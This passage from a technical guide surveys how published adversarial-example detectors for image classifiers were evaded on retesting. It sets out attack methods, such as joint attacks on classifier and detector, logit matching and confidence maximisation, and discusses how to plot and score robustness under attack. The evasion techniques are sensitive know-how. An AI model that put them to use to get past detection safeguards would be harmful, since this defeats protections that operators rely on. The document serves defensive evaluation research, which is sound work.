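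The evaluator can often tell why an attack failed by recording how each failed attempt ended. If the label never changed, the detector's part of the loss may be too strong, or the classifier may be robust on that image. If the label changed but the detector rejected every candidate, the attack needs a better loss or gradient for the detector.

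## Published defences whose reported robustness fell when retested

Four papers published between 2017 and 2023 retested detectors proposed by other researchers and found all of them less robust than first reported. Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defences in 2020, including several detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues retested four detectors in 2021, and Chen and colleagues retested CCAT in 2023.

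The first two groups guarded against picking defences that were easy to break. Carlini and Wagner chose the first seven papers to propose such detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had selected, whatever the result.

### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists and attacks the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's weights and can attack the classifier and detector together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the perturbations also working against the real system.

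Even Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attack was stronger than the ones many of the detectors' designers had used. It searched iteratively for the smallest perturbation that gives a chosen wrong label. Two common choices among the designers were the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, although the attack was not designed to evade them.

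In the table below, "distortion" is the average ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations. On an undefended MNIST classifier it was 2.05.

| What the defence relies on | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it fully |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always evaded on MNIST, distortion 2.26 |
| A separate network that reads the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always evaded on MNIST, distortion 2.31 |
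| A separate network that reads an inner layer | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 but rejected 28% of clean images | Evaded on CIFAR-10, distortion 0.227 (0.169 undefended) |
| The image's later principal components | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
| Discarding all but the first principal components | No separate result | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62% on MNIST but rejected 37% of clean images | No attack needed |
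| A statistical comparison of two batches of images | Missed 100 attacked MNIST images and 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | No attack needed |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, distortion 3.81 |
| Variation when random units are off | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, distortion 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks on MNIST | Evaded with no extra distortion |

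These results don't convert into robust accuracy with detection. That measure fixes a perturbation budget ε and counts the images on which the attack fails, while Carlini and Wagner let the attack use as large a perturbation as it needed and then measured its size. A detector that doubles the perturbation needed makes the attack harder and might still score well at a small enough ε. The retest shows that these detectors can't reliably catch attacked images, but it doesn't show how robust the better ones were at any particular ε.

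The third row shows the detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small network attached to an inner layer of a trained classifier. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and confirmed that it caught 99% of images made with the two simple attacks. The best version they could train caught 81% of images made with their own attack, which still targeted only the classifier, and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images. They found the detector hard to train, so a better-tuned version might have done somewhat better.

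That wouldn't have helped against an attacker with full knowledge. When they attacked the classifier and detector as one function, they evaded the detector with perturbations only 34% larger than before, and the images still looked the same as the originals. Hiding the detector's weights also made little difference. They trained two copies of the detector on different halves of the data and attacked one of them, assuming the attacker knew the classifier. Of the resulting images, 84% also got past the other copy, and the rate rose to 98% when they allowed perturbations 28% larger.

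The dropout detector, in the ninth row, performed best. At a threshold that rejected under 1% of clean MNIST images, it caught 96% of the adversarial images made with the simple attacks. Against the stronger zero-knowledge attack, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who used only a fixed attack would have had good reason to recommend it.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector needed the revised joint attack to evade it. The perturbations had to be about five times larger than usual on CIFAR-10, though people still couldn't see them, and on MNIST they were close to visible. Because the images had to fool the network whichever units were off, they also worked well on other networks, and in the limited-knowledge test 90% of them transferred to a model trained on different data. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not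 completely broken.

One of the detectors relied on a quirk of MNIST. Attacked images had unusual weight on the last principal components, the directions in which clean images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border. Nearly all clean digits have a pure black border, and an ordinary attack slightly lightens some of those pixels. An attacker can leave the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border.

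### Detectors whose designers had tried an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, which had appeared at three leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted the designers of each defence before publishing. Twelve groups confirmed that the new results were accurate, and the thirteenth didn't respond.

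**The Odds are Odd** (2019), by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, looks at how random noise affects the classifier's logits. If the classifier labels an image $x$ as class $y$, the detector computes this quantity for every other class $i$, averaging over random noise $\delta$:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\right] + \left(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\right)$$

The system rejects the image if the total is too high for any class. The first term is high if noise tends to change the label, and the second is high if the classifier was very confident without noise. Suppose the predicted class of a clean image leads another class by 6, and noise reduces the lead to 5. The total is −5 + 6 = 1. A PGD image might have a lead of 20 that noise reduces to 8, for a total of −8 + 20 = 12. An attacked image just across a class boundary might have a lead of only 0.5, but noise puts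 the other class ahead by 4, so the total is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. A threshold of 3 would accept the clean image and reject both attacked ones.

The designers tested an adaptive attack that ran PGD on gradients averaged over the noise, which makes the wrong label stable and lowers the first term. But PGD kept raising the classifier's confidence, so the second term made the attack detectable. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞.

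Tramèr and colleagues used the designers' code and the same budget for their logit-matching attack, which kept the lead at a normal size. The attack lowered the detection rate to 17%, and to 0% with averaging over the noise. Every attacked image fooled the classifier, so the robust accuracy with detection was zero. Tramèr and colleagues don't give the clean rejection rate behind either figure, but a detector that flags no attacks is doing worse than it does on clean images. They also cite a very similar attack that Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran developed independently in 2019.

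**A generative classifier** by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) was harder to analyse. For each class, it encodes the image, reconstructs the image and its label from random samples, and combines four terms into a score. A detector then rejects the image if the class probabilities look unusual for the predicted class. In the original evaluation, the classifier kept some accuracy even against attacks with very large budgets, which was a warning sign.

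Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone, without trying to evade the detector, brought the classifier's accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector flagged only 20% and 10% of the attacked images, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the system classifies features computed by another pretrained network. Changing an image so that its features matched those of a clean image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time, and 100% of the time once they held the system's random draws fixed.

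**Hu, Yu and colleagues** (2019) combined two tests that seem impossible for an attacked image to pass together. The first adds noise to the image and rejects it if the class probabilities change much, which catches attacked images close to a class boundary. The second rejects the image if changing its label takes too many gradient steps, which catches attacked images far from a boundary. Clean images usually pass both tests because random noise rarely changes their label but a deliberate attack can change it easily.

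The designers' own adaptive attack summed four loss terms, one to fool the classifier and three to pass the tests, with little control over their relative weights. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term dominated and the others hardly affected the result, so they replaced the loss with a simple search. They first ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confidently misclassified image, which passes the noise test but fails the step-count test. They then searched the straight line between that image and the clean one. If a point on the line was still too far from the boundary, they moved closer to the clean image, and if noise changed its probabilities too much, they moved back towards the PGD image. For many images, some point on the line passed both tests. When they found none, they started again with a new PGD image.

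(Anyone who reimplements this should check the direction of the search. With the paper's own formula for the line, its update rule moves the wrong way.)

With the same budgets as the original paper, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues don't repeat the designers' overall detection rate, so their account has no earlier figure to compare with this result.

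### How GAT lost part of its robustness

GAT, by Yin and colleagues, is the most encouraging of these cases. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive retesting and wrote that its designers seemed to have done everything right.

In GAT, the "dog" detector should give a high score to clean pictures of dogs and a low score to everything else, even after an attacker has perturbed a picture of a cat to look as much like a dog as the budget allows. If $h_i$ is the score from the detector for class $i$ and $\sigma$ converts scores to values between 0 and 1, then for an image $x$ of class $y$ the training raises the first quantity below and lowers the second:

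$$\sigma(h_y(x)), \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sigma(h_i(x+\delta)) \quad \text{for every } i \neq y$$

The integrated version uses these detectors to check the class that an ordinary classifier predicts. The generative version picks the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

Yin and colleagues tested the detectors individually with standard attacks and then attacked the full system. When they perturbed an input without limit to raise a detector's score, it became a recognisable picture of that detector's class. This is usually a good sign, because it means the gradients carry real information about the image. But the attack on the full system was weak because its loss could increase without bringing the attack closer to a misclassified input that the system would accept.

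For the generative version, Tramèr and colleagues again targeted one wrong class at a time, raising its score first above every other class's score and then above the threshold.

| Version of GAT, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Designers' attack | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

All four figures are robust accuracies at a clean rejection rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues don't say whether they count a rejected clean image as a failure, but at that rate the choice could change a figure by at most about five points, far less than the falls of 19 and 18 points.

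The generative version fell below ordinary adversarial training, though it kept more than a third of its images. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that a better attack would lower the figures much further, because the defence was simple and their attack would gain little from more steps. GAT's training never requires the correct detector to keep a high score on a perturbed image, so an attacker can lower the "cat" score of a cat image while raising its "dog" score. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that training all the detectors on every perturbed image might make this harder.

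### Four detectors reduced to zero

Bryniarski and colleagues chose four detectors from security and machine-learning conferences that nobody had yet broken:

- The Honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond strongly to small planted patterns. Attacks tend to find these patterns because they are an easy way to change the label, and the detector rejects images that produce a similar internal response.
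- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activity in the classifier's dense layers.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) runs the image through a second classifier with a slightly different class boundary and looks for disagreement between their outputs.
- SPAM, a detector borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images, looks for unusual patterns in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

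The table gives the share of attacks that ended in an accepted error, so higher is worse for the defence. The retest columns show the better of the selective and orthogonal attacks, except for SPAM, where Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal attack.

| Detector | Designers' result | Retest, ε = 0.01, 5% clean rejection | Retest, ε = 0.031, 5% clean rejection | Retest, ε = 0.031, 50% clean rejection |
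|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| SID, CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM, ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

They summarise this as 0% accuracy at a 0% detection rate, which holds at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) with thresholds that reject 5% of clean images. At ε = 0.01, the attack on DLA failed on 17% of images, so it may have had some value against very small perturbations. However, the attacks targeted one randomly chosen wrong class per image, so their success rates probably understate the vulnerability.

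The 50% column shows that even a very strict threshold would have helped little. For Honeypot, the text and the table give different attack success rates, one above 99.9% and the other 92%. At either rate, the system would reject half of all clean images and still let most attacks through. SPAM blocked 38% of the attacks at this setting, the best result of the four, but no operator could accept rejecting that many clean images.

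Bryniarski and colleagues used the original code and trained models for the first three detectors. They sent the attacked images for Honeypot and DLA to the designers, who confirmed that the images got past their systems. The SPAM result is weaker because they attacked a rebuilt version with a different decision rule. They also didn't test a more elaborate version that the designers proposed, because they expected it to add little.

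### A stronger attack on CCAT

Chen and colleagues retested CCAT by training models according to the original instructions, then running two attacks on them: their own class-by-class attack and one similar to the attack Stutz and colleagues had used. The figures are robust accuracy with detection. The smaller budget in each pair was used in training.

| Data | Budget in ℓ∞ | Original type of attack | Stronger attack |
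|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The larger budgets matter most because the main advantage claimed for CCAT was that it would keep working beyond the budget used in training. It seemed to do so under the original type of attack, where doubling the budget on SVHN reduced robustness by less than two percentage points. Such a small drop should have looked suspicious, since an attacker with twice the budget can make all of the old perturbations and many new ones. Under the stronger attack, doubling the budget reduced robustness by 36 points on SVHN and 19 on CIFAR-10.

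Some of the difference between the attacks' results may come from longer searching, since the stronger attack took about 27,000 steps per image and the original type took 10,000 (ten random starts of 1,000 steps each).

The clean rejection rate appears to be the same in both columns. At the training budgets, the stronger attack's figures exactly match those in Chen and colleagues' main comparison, which used targets of 1% on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the threshold rejected 9.1% of all clean test images, including those that CCAT would have got wrong.

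The 43.7% is a new measurement on retrained models, not a figure that Stutz and colleagues published. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Stutz and colleagues reported an error of 11.9%. Chen and colleagues measured 14.7% when they repeated that kind of attack, and 24.5% with the stronger attack. At ε = 0.3, the three errors were 7.4%, 11.5% and 16.8%. The two papers score errors slightly differently. For example, Chen and colleagues count rejected clean images as failures, and CCAT rejected 1.8% of clean images on MNIST. The rest of the increase from the first figure to the second probably comes from retraining and different attack settings.

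Chen and colleagues had a competing defence, CPR, which gave them a reason to make CCAT look bad. But an accepted error is easy to confirm, so a rival's successful attack is much better evidence than a failed one.

### Why the original figures were too high

**Some designers used only fixed attacks.** This was the usual problem in 2017, and it's the easiest to spot. The detector learns to recognise images from one attack, and the test uses more images from that same attack. A detector that uses the principal components of the classifier's inner layers caught 80% of attacked images in its designers' test without rejecting any clean ones. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested it on images from their stronger attack, its first stage caught 62% of them on MNIST but also rejected 37% of clean images. The full detector, which rejects an image if any of its stages does, rejected 92% of clean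 images.

**A joint attack can stall or optimise the wrong objective.** By 2020 this had become the more common mistake. The attack on the dropout detector failed at first because its two parts varied on very different scales. The designers' attack on The Odds are Odd kept raising the confidence, which let the defence detect it. GAT's designers used a loss that could improve without helping the attack. Tramèr and colleagues add that many designers reuse an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They argue that for any given attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. Surviving a known adaptive attack is therefore only a basic check.

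**The gradients may give the attack no useful signal.** For example, the PGD attack in Hu and colleagues' evaluation used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so a small gradient produced a small step. When a classifier is confident, the gradient of the usual loss can be 0.00001 or smaller, compared with as much as 1 when two classes are almost tied. An attack that starts from a confidently classified image then hardly moves.

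At ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% of the time with a loss based on the difference between logits, whose gradient varies much less in size. Tramèr and colleagues normally see a difference of a few points at most between these two attacks, so they read the code and found the missing sign. The designers said they had left it out on purpose. The same code also counted the steps in the detector's second test, so the omission probably weakened the detector as well as the attack.

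Hu and colleagues had also used BPDA to get gradients for two of their four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA can make a function suitable for gradient descent only if the function is already almost differentiable, and that attackers have to account for this when choosing a loss.

### How detector papers of 2025 and 2026 test themselves

Some recent papers avoid the mistakes common in 2017. Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked both parts together, fixed the threshold beforehand and reported results at more than one clean rejection rate. Their figure of 33.7% at a 5% rate is modest enough to suggest that the attack worked.

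Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also fixed their thresholds beforehand and attacked both networks in a perfect-knowledge test, but their evasion rate of about 57% covers only images that had already fooled the classifier. A retest could report the result over the whole test set and add searches for each wrong class, along with selective and orthogonal steps. The design also gives some reason for caution, because the detector is a second neural network, and Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that detectors of this general kind were the least effective of the ten they tested.

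SAEgis, the 2026 detector for vision-language models that uses a sparse autoencoder, has a threshold fixed on clean images before the test. But its detection figures for M-Attack come from attacks that were not designed to evade it, so they are zero-knowledge results. To test it with full knowledge, an evaluator would have to add the detector to the attack's loss. The detector's score counts suspicious features, so it changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack would need a smooth substitute, such as the total strength of those features.

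USAD (2026) also sets its threshold at a stated clean rejection rate, but it tests batches of images, so the share of batches it detects can't be compared with robust accuracy with detection, which counts single images. The batch detector that Carlini and Wagner tested failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. That doesn't mean USAD would fail too, but a retest should include an attack that targets the batch score directly, and should vary how many images in each batch are attacked, since a real attacker may need only one image to succeed.

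The figures for all four systems come from their designers, as did the original figures for Honeypot and GAT. Automated tools can't yet replace an independent retest. Tramèr and colleagues point out that AutoAttack doesn't apply directly to systems with a detector, so someone has to write a new attack for each one. Writing one is much easier if the designers publish their code and trained models. Carlini and Wagner couldn't get code for seven of the ten detectors they studied, even after asking. Four years later, the designers of three detectors gave Bryniarski and colleagues working models, and each attack on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

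## Drawing accuracy–rejection curves under attack

The invented system has a robust accuracy with detection of 62% when its threshold rejects 5% of clean images. An operator who can tolerate rejecting only 1%, or can accept 20%, needs the accuracy at that rate, and which of two defences scores higher can depend on the rate. A curve over many thresholds covers all these cases, but the usual curves were developed for classifiers that face no attacker.

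### What the usual curves leave out

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, plotted accuracy on the accepted inputs against the rejection rate. They compared classifiers for medical gene-expression data, where giving no answer is safer than giving a doubtful one. Each curve starts at the classifier's accuracy with nothing rejected. Someone who needs a certain accuracy chooses the classifier that reaches it with the fewest rejections, and someone who can tolerate a certain rejection rate chooses the classifier with the highest curve at that rate. The best classifier can depend on the rate. On one synthetic dataset, a support vector machine had an accuracy of about 87% without rejection and a random forest 85%, but the forest was more accurate at a rejection rate of 50%.

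The risk–coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010, plots selective risk against coverage. When predictions are scored as right or wrong, it is the accuracy–rejection curve with both axes reversed.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with that of an ideal system, which accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without rejection is $a$, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 up to $c = a$ and $a/c$ beyond it. The invented classifier gets 92% of clean images right, so at 95% coverage the ideal accuracy is 0.92/0.95, or 96.8%, while the system's actual accuracy is 92.6%.

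The detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of attacked inputs that the system rejects against the share of clean inputs that it rejects. It doesn't show whether the classifier labels the accepted inputs correctly. The classifier may label an accepted attacked image correctly or an accepted clean image incorrectly, so two systems with the same ROC curve can have very different robust accuracies.

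The accuracy–rejection curve has other gaps. Condessa and colleagues point out that accuracy on accepted inputs is 100% both for a system that rejects exactly its errors and for one that also rejects many correct answers. On attacked inputs, the attacker also influences the rejection rate, so the operator controls neither axis. The curve also omits the rejection rate on clean inputs.

An attacker can even ruin the curve without changing the classifier's accuracy. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked the confidence of the image classifier EfficientNet. Under their strongest attack, about 20% of the classifier's most confident predictions, which a system with a strict confidence threshold would accept, were wrong.

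### Plotting robust accuracy against clean rejection

For a system under attack, a more useful plot has the clean rejection rate on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy with detection on the vertical axis. The operator chooses the clean rejection rate by setting the threshold, and the attacker can't change it afterwards.

The evaluator picks several target rates in advance, calibrates a threshold for each, and reruns the joint attack at each threshold. The attack can skip images that the system rejects or misclassifies when clean, because these already count as failures.

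Suppose the invented system gets these results at four thresholds. In the last two columns, the attacker causes an accepted error wherever possible and leaves all other images unchanged.

| Clean rejection rate | Accepted and correct when clean | Of these, open to an accepted error | Robust accuracy with detection | Inputs accepted under attack | Accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 914 | 364 | 55% | 998 | 55.1% |
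| 5% | 880 | 260 | 62% | 980 | 63.3% |
| 10% | 835 | 225 | 61% | 940 | 64.9% |
| 20% | 745 | 165 | 58% | 850 | 68.2% |

Robust accuracy rises and then falls because a stricter threshold protects some images and loses others. An image becomes protected when the detector starts to reject every misclassified copy that the attacker can make, and an image that was already safe is lost when the detector starts to reject its clean version. Suppose that moving from 1% to 5% protects 86 images and loses 16, a gain of 70. Moving from 5% to 10% might protect another 20 and lose 30, and moving from 10% to 20% might protect 25 and lose 55. Beyond 5%, the detector already rejects the easy attacks, so most of the extra rejections fall on harmless images.

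Accuracy among accepted inputs rises throughout. Under this attack, the system gives 40 fewer correct answers at the 20% rate than at 5%, but also 90 fewer wrong ones, so this accuracy improves. An evaluator who plotted only this measure might recommend the strictest of the four thresholds.

The two plots differ most at the far end. A system that rejects a share $r$ of all clean images can't have a robust accuracy with detection above $1 - r$, so the curve must reach zero when the system rejects everything. Nadeem and colleagues give every accuracy–rejection curve an accuracy of 100% at that point. (Accuracy has no natural value when nothing is accepted, and Rabanser and Papernot set it to zero.)

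The top of the curve may not be the best operating point, and small differences near it may be noise. Between the 5% and 10% rates, only 50 images changed status, 20 one way and 30 the other, a split that could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who picks the threshold from the curve should do so on one set of images and report the robust accuracy on another.

Repeating the attack at four thresholds can take less than four times the computation of a single attack. If only the threshold changes, any image that the system accepts at a strict threshold is also accepted at a looser one. The evaluator can therefore start with the strictest threshold, carry every accepted error over to the looser ones, and attack only the remaining images. In the invented example, this reduces the total number of images to attack across the four thresholds from 3,374 to 2,724. Carrying errors over also prevents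 the impossible result that the attacker seems to get fewer accepted errors at a looser threshold.

Some designs don't allow this shortcut. With CPR, an input that passes at one search radius may not pass at another, so the evaluator has to test every stored copy again. A network with a built-in reject option may give only one point per trained model. The evaluator should then plot the few points without joining them.

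### Why one stored set of attacked images is not enough

An attacker can make new inputs for each threshold, so the curve needs a separate attack at each one. Running the attack once, saving the attacked images, and moving the threshold afterwards follows the usual method for drawing a ROC curve, which works only for a fixed collection of inputs.

An attack on a detector that rejects inputs with a suspicion score above 0.50 might stop when it finds a misclassified copy of an image with a score of 0.48, since the system accepts it. If the evaluator then lowers the threshold to 0.40, the system rejects the stored copy and the image counts as robust. But another 100 attack steps might have brought the score down to 0.35, which the system would accept even at the lower threshold.

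Many joint attacks stop optimizing against the detector once it accepts the input, so the stored adversarial examples cluster just below the threshold used in the attack. Even a slightly stricter threshold then seems to stop most of the attacks.

Suppose that the evaluator stores the copies found on the 260 vulnerable images at the 5% rate and reuses them at the other rates.

| Clean rejection rate | Attack repeated at each threshold | Copies stored at the 5% rate |
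|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 65% |
| 5% | 62% | 62% |
| 10% | 61% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% | 72% |

At the 10% rate, 835 clean images are accepted and correct, and in this example only 95 of the stored copies still pass the detector, which gives 74%. This figure is too high, because 225 images are actually vulnerable. The figure at the 1% rate is also too high. All 260 stored copies still pass the looser threshold, but the attack did not search for the 104 further errors that the stricter threshold had blocked.

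Reusing a stored set of adversarial examples can overstate a system's robustness but never understate it, because every error the system makes on the set is real. The overestimate is smallest at the threshold the attack used, so a dip in the curve at exactly one threshold is a reason to check whether the evaluator ran the attack only there.

### The exception for confidence thresholds

If the detector is a threshold on the classifier's own confidence, one stored set can be enough. For each image, the evaluator needs the most confident wrong answer that any perturbation within the budget can produce:

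$$M(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x),\ \hat{y}(x') \neq y} \text{conf}(x')$$

As before, $\hat{y}(x')$ is the predicted class and $\text{conf}(x')$ its probability. If the system accepts any wrong answer at threshold $\tau$, it also accepts the most confident one. An attack can therefore cause an accepted error on $x$ exactly when that answer's confidence, $M(x)$, is at least $\tau$, so computing $M(x)$ once is enough for every threshold.

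For example, an attacker may be able to produce wrong answers with confidences of 0.55, 0.81 and 0.93 on the same image. If the evaluator stores only the 0.55 example, the image will wrongly count as robust at a threshold of 0.6. Storing the 0.93 example gives the correct result at every threshold, provided that no wrong answer with higher confidence is possible. Stutz and colleagues evaluate CCAT this way, pooling the adversarial examples from all attacks and restarts and keeping only the most confident one for each test image.

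Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2018) based the evaluation in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models* on this idea. They named the attack MaxConfidence and argued that attacks written for classifiers without a threshold tend to understate how vulnerable thresholded ones are. For each threshold, their success–failure curve plots the share of clean inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and misclassifies.

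Both shares are out of all inputs, so the attacker can't improve the result by forcing rejections. Both can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter, so this curve has no peak. For the invented system, success falls from 91.4% to 88.0%, 83.5% and 74.5% over the four thresholds, and failure falls from 44.8% to 36%, 33% and 27%. The first step lowers success by 3.4 points and failure by 8.8, while the last lowers success by 9 points and failure by 6. A reader who knows how much worse an accepted error is than a lost answer can choose a threshold. Neither axis shows forced rejections, so anyone who cares about them also needs the standard robust accuracy.

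The argument for a single stored set depends on finding the true maximum, which a real search may miss. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a tool for combining several attacks, notes that an attacker who knows the threshold can make better use of limited computing time. The attacker can concentrate on images where no wrong answer has reached the threshold yet, instead of raising confidence from 0.95 to 0.97 on an image where one already has. An evaluator with one stored set should therefore still rerun the attack at the threshold that matters most and check whether the result drops.

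At thresholds below one half, an attack that maximizes the highest wrong-class probability might select a copy that the classifier still labels correctly. For example, it could choose a copy with probability 0.48 for a wrong class and 0.50 for the true class over one with 0.45 and 0.40, even though the classifier mislabels only the second. The evaluator has to keep the misclassified copy with the highest confidence.

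The same reasoning would work for a separate detector with a fixed numerical score if an attack could find the misclassified copy with the lowest score. That search is harder because causing a misclassification often conflicts with lowering the detector's score, so repeating the attack at each threshold is safer for such detectors.

### What a single area score hides

Many papers summarize a curve by the area under it. For a ROC curve this is the AUROC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that guesses at random has 0.5.

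Take a detector that catches 70% of attacks at a clean rejection rate of 1% and 98% at a rate of 5%. With straight lines between those points and the corners of the plot, the area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01)(0.70) + (0.04)\,\tfrac{0.70 + 0.98}{2} + (0.95)\,\tfrac{0.98 + 1}{2} \approx 0.978$$

The detector has an AUROC of 0.98 but misses 30% of attacks when it rejects 1% of clean inputs. About 96% of the area comes from clean rejection rates above 5%, where few operators would run the system. If the detector caught no attacks at clean rejection rates up to 1% and still caught 98% at 5%, the AUROC would fall only to 0.96.

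Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) for another reason. At low coverage the system accepts very few inputs, so a single confident error sharply raises the selective risk. AURC averages these risks over all levels of coverage, which gives such errors far too much weight. Among 1,000 images ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds almost eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in 500th place. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve also gives confident errors too much weight.

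One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared two confidence scores, each with its own classifier. One system had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better, but the other had the better AURC. Four confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused the first four peaks in the more accurate system's curve. The images behind such errors were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled.

Their alternative replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, which they call the generalized risk. On attacked inputs this is the accepted-error rate. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, averages it over all levels of coverage:

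$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})\, dc, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 P(\text{wrong and accepted})\, dc$$

An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, the change altered the top three scores on five of the datasets. AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy $a$ and to the AUROC for telling the classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones:

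$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the invented classifier on clean images, where $a = 0.92$, random rejection would give 0.04 and perfect ranking would give 0.0032. AUROC alone does not measure the classifier's accuracy, which is a serious limitation when a defence changes both the classifier and the detector.

AUGRC is the better average, but it still includes coverage levels at which the system rejects nine inputs in ten. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases where some levels are irrelevant. In an adversarial evaluation, each threshold needs its own attack, so the evaluator also has to decide how to calculate an area over thresholds. Most papers use one stored set of adversarial inputs for all thresholds, and the bias of that set carries over to the area.

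### Evidential adversarial training

A July 2026 training method by Sournac and colleagues shows how much can depend on that stored set. They state their goal in terms of a risk–coverage curve for attacked inputs. They want the lowest selective risk under attack, subject to a minimum coverage on the same inputs. The minimum keeps the system from rejecting everything.

Their method, EV-AT (evidential adversarial training), doesn't optimise this goal directly. The network gives each class an amount of evidence, zero or more. The method adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get the class probabilities. With ten classes, evidence of 30 for "dog" and none for the rest gives "dog" a probability of 31/40, or 0.775. With no evidence for any class, each gets 0.1. The system rejects an input if the entropy of these probabilities is too high.

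During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of these amounts. The loss has one term for learning the correct label and appropriate evidence on clean images, and another that penalises the change caused by the attack. Neither term contains a threshold or a target coverage. The idea is that an attack that can't change the evidence much can't easily turn an uncertain answer into a confident wrong one.

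Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same two network designs, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds for each method. Their main attack was AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack was 71.84% for EV-AT and 70.29% for TRADES-AWP, the best of the other methods in overall trade-off. AUGRC, averaged the same way and expressed in percent, was 6.52 for EV-AT and 7.68 for TRADES-AWP.

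Part of this improvement seems to come from AWP, an existing technique that EV-AT uses to perturb the network's weights during training. In a test with one kind of augmentation, removing AWP raised the AUGRC from 6.67 to 8.21, worse than the 7.93 of plain adversarial training. The special attack on the evidence may matter less than expected, since replacing it with an ordinary attack on the classification loss gave a slightly better AUGRC of 6.38, with nearly the same accuracy.

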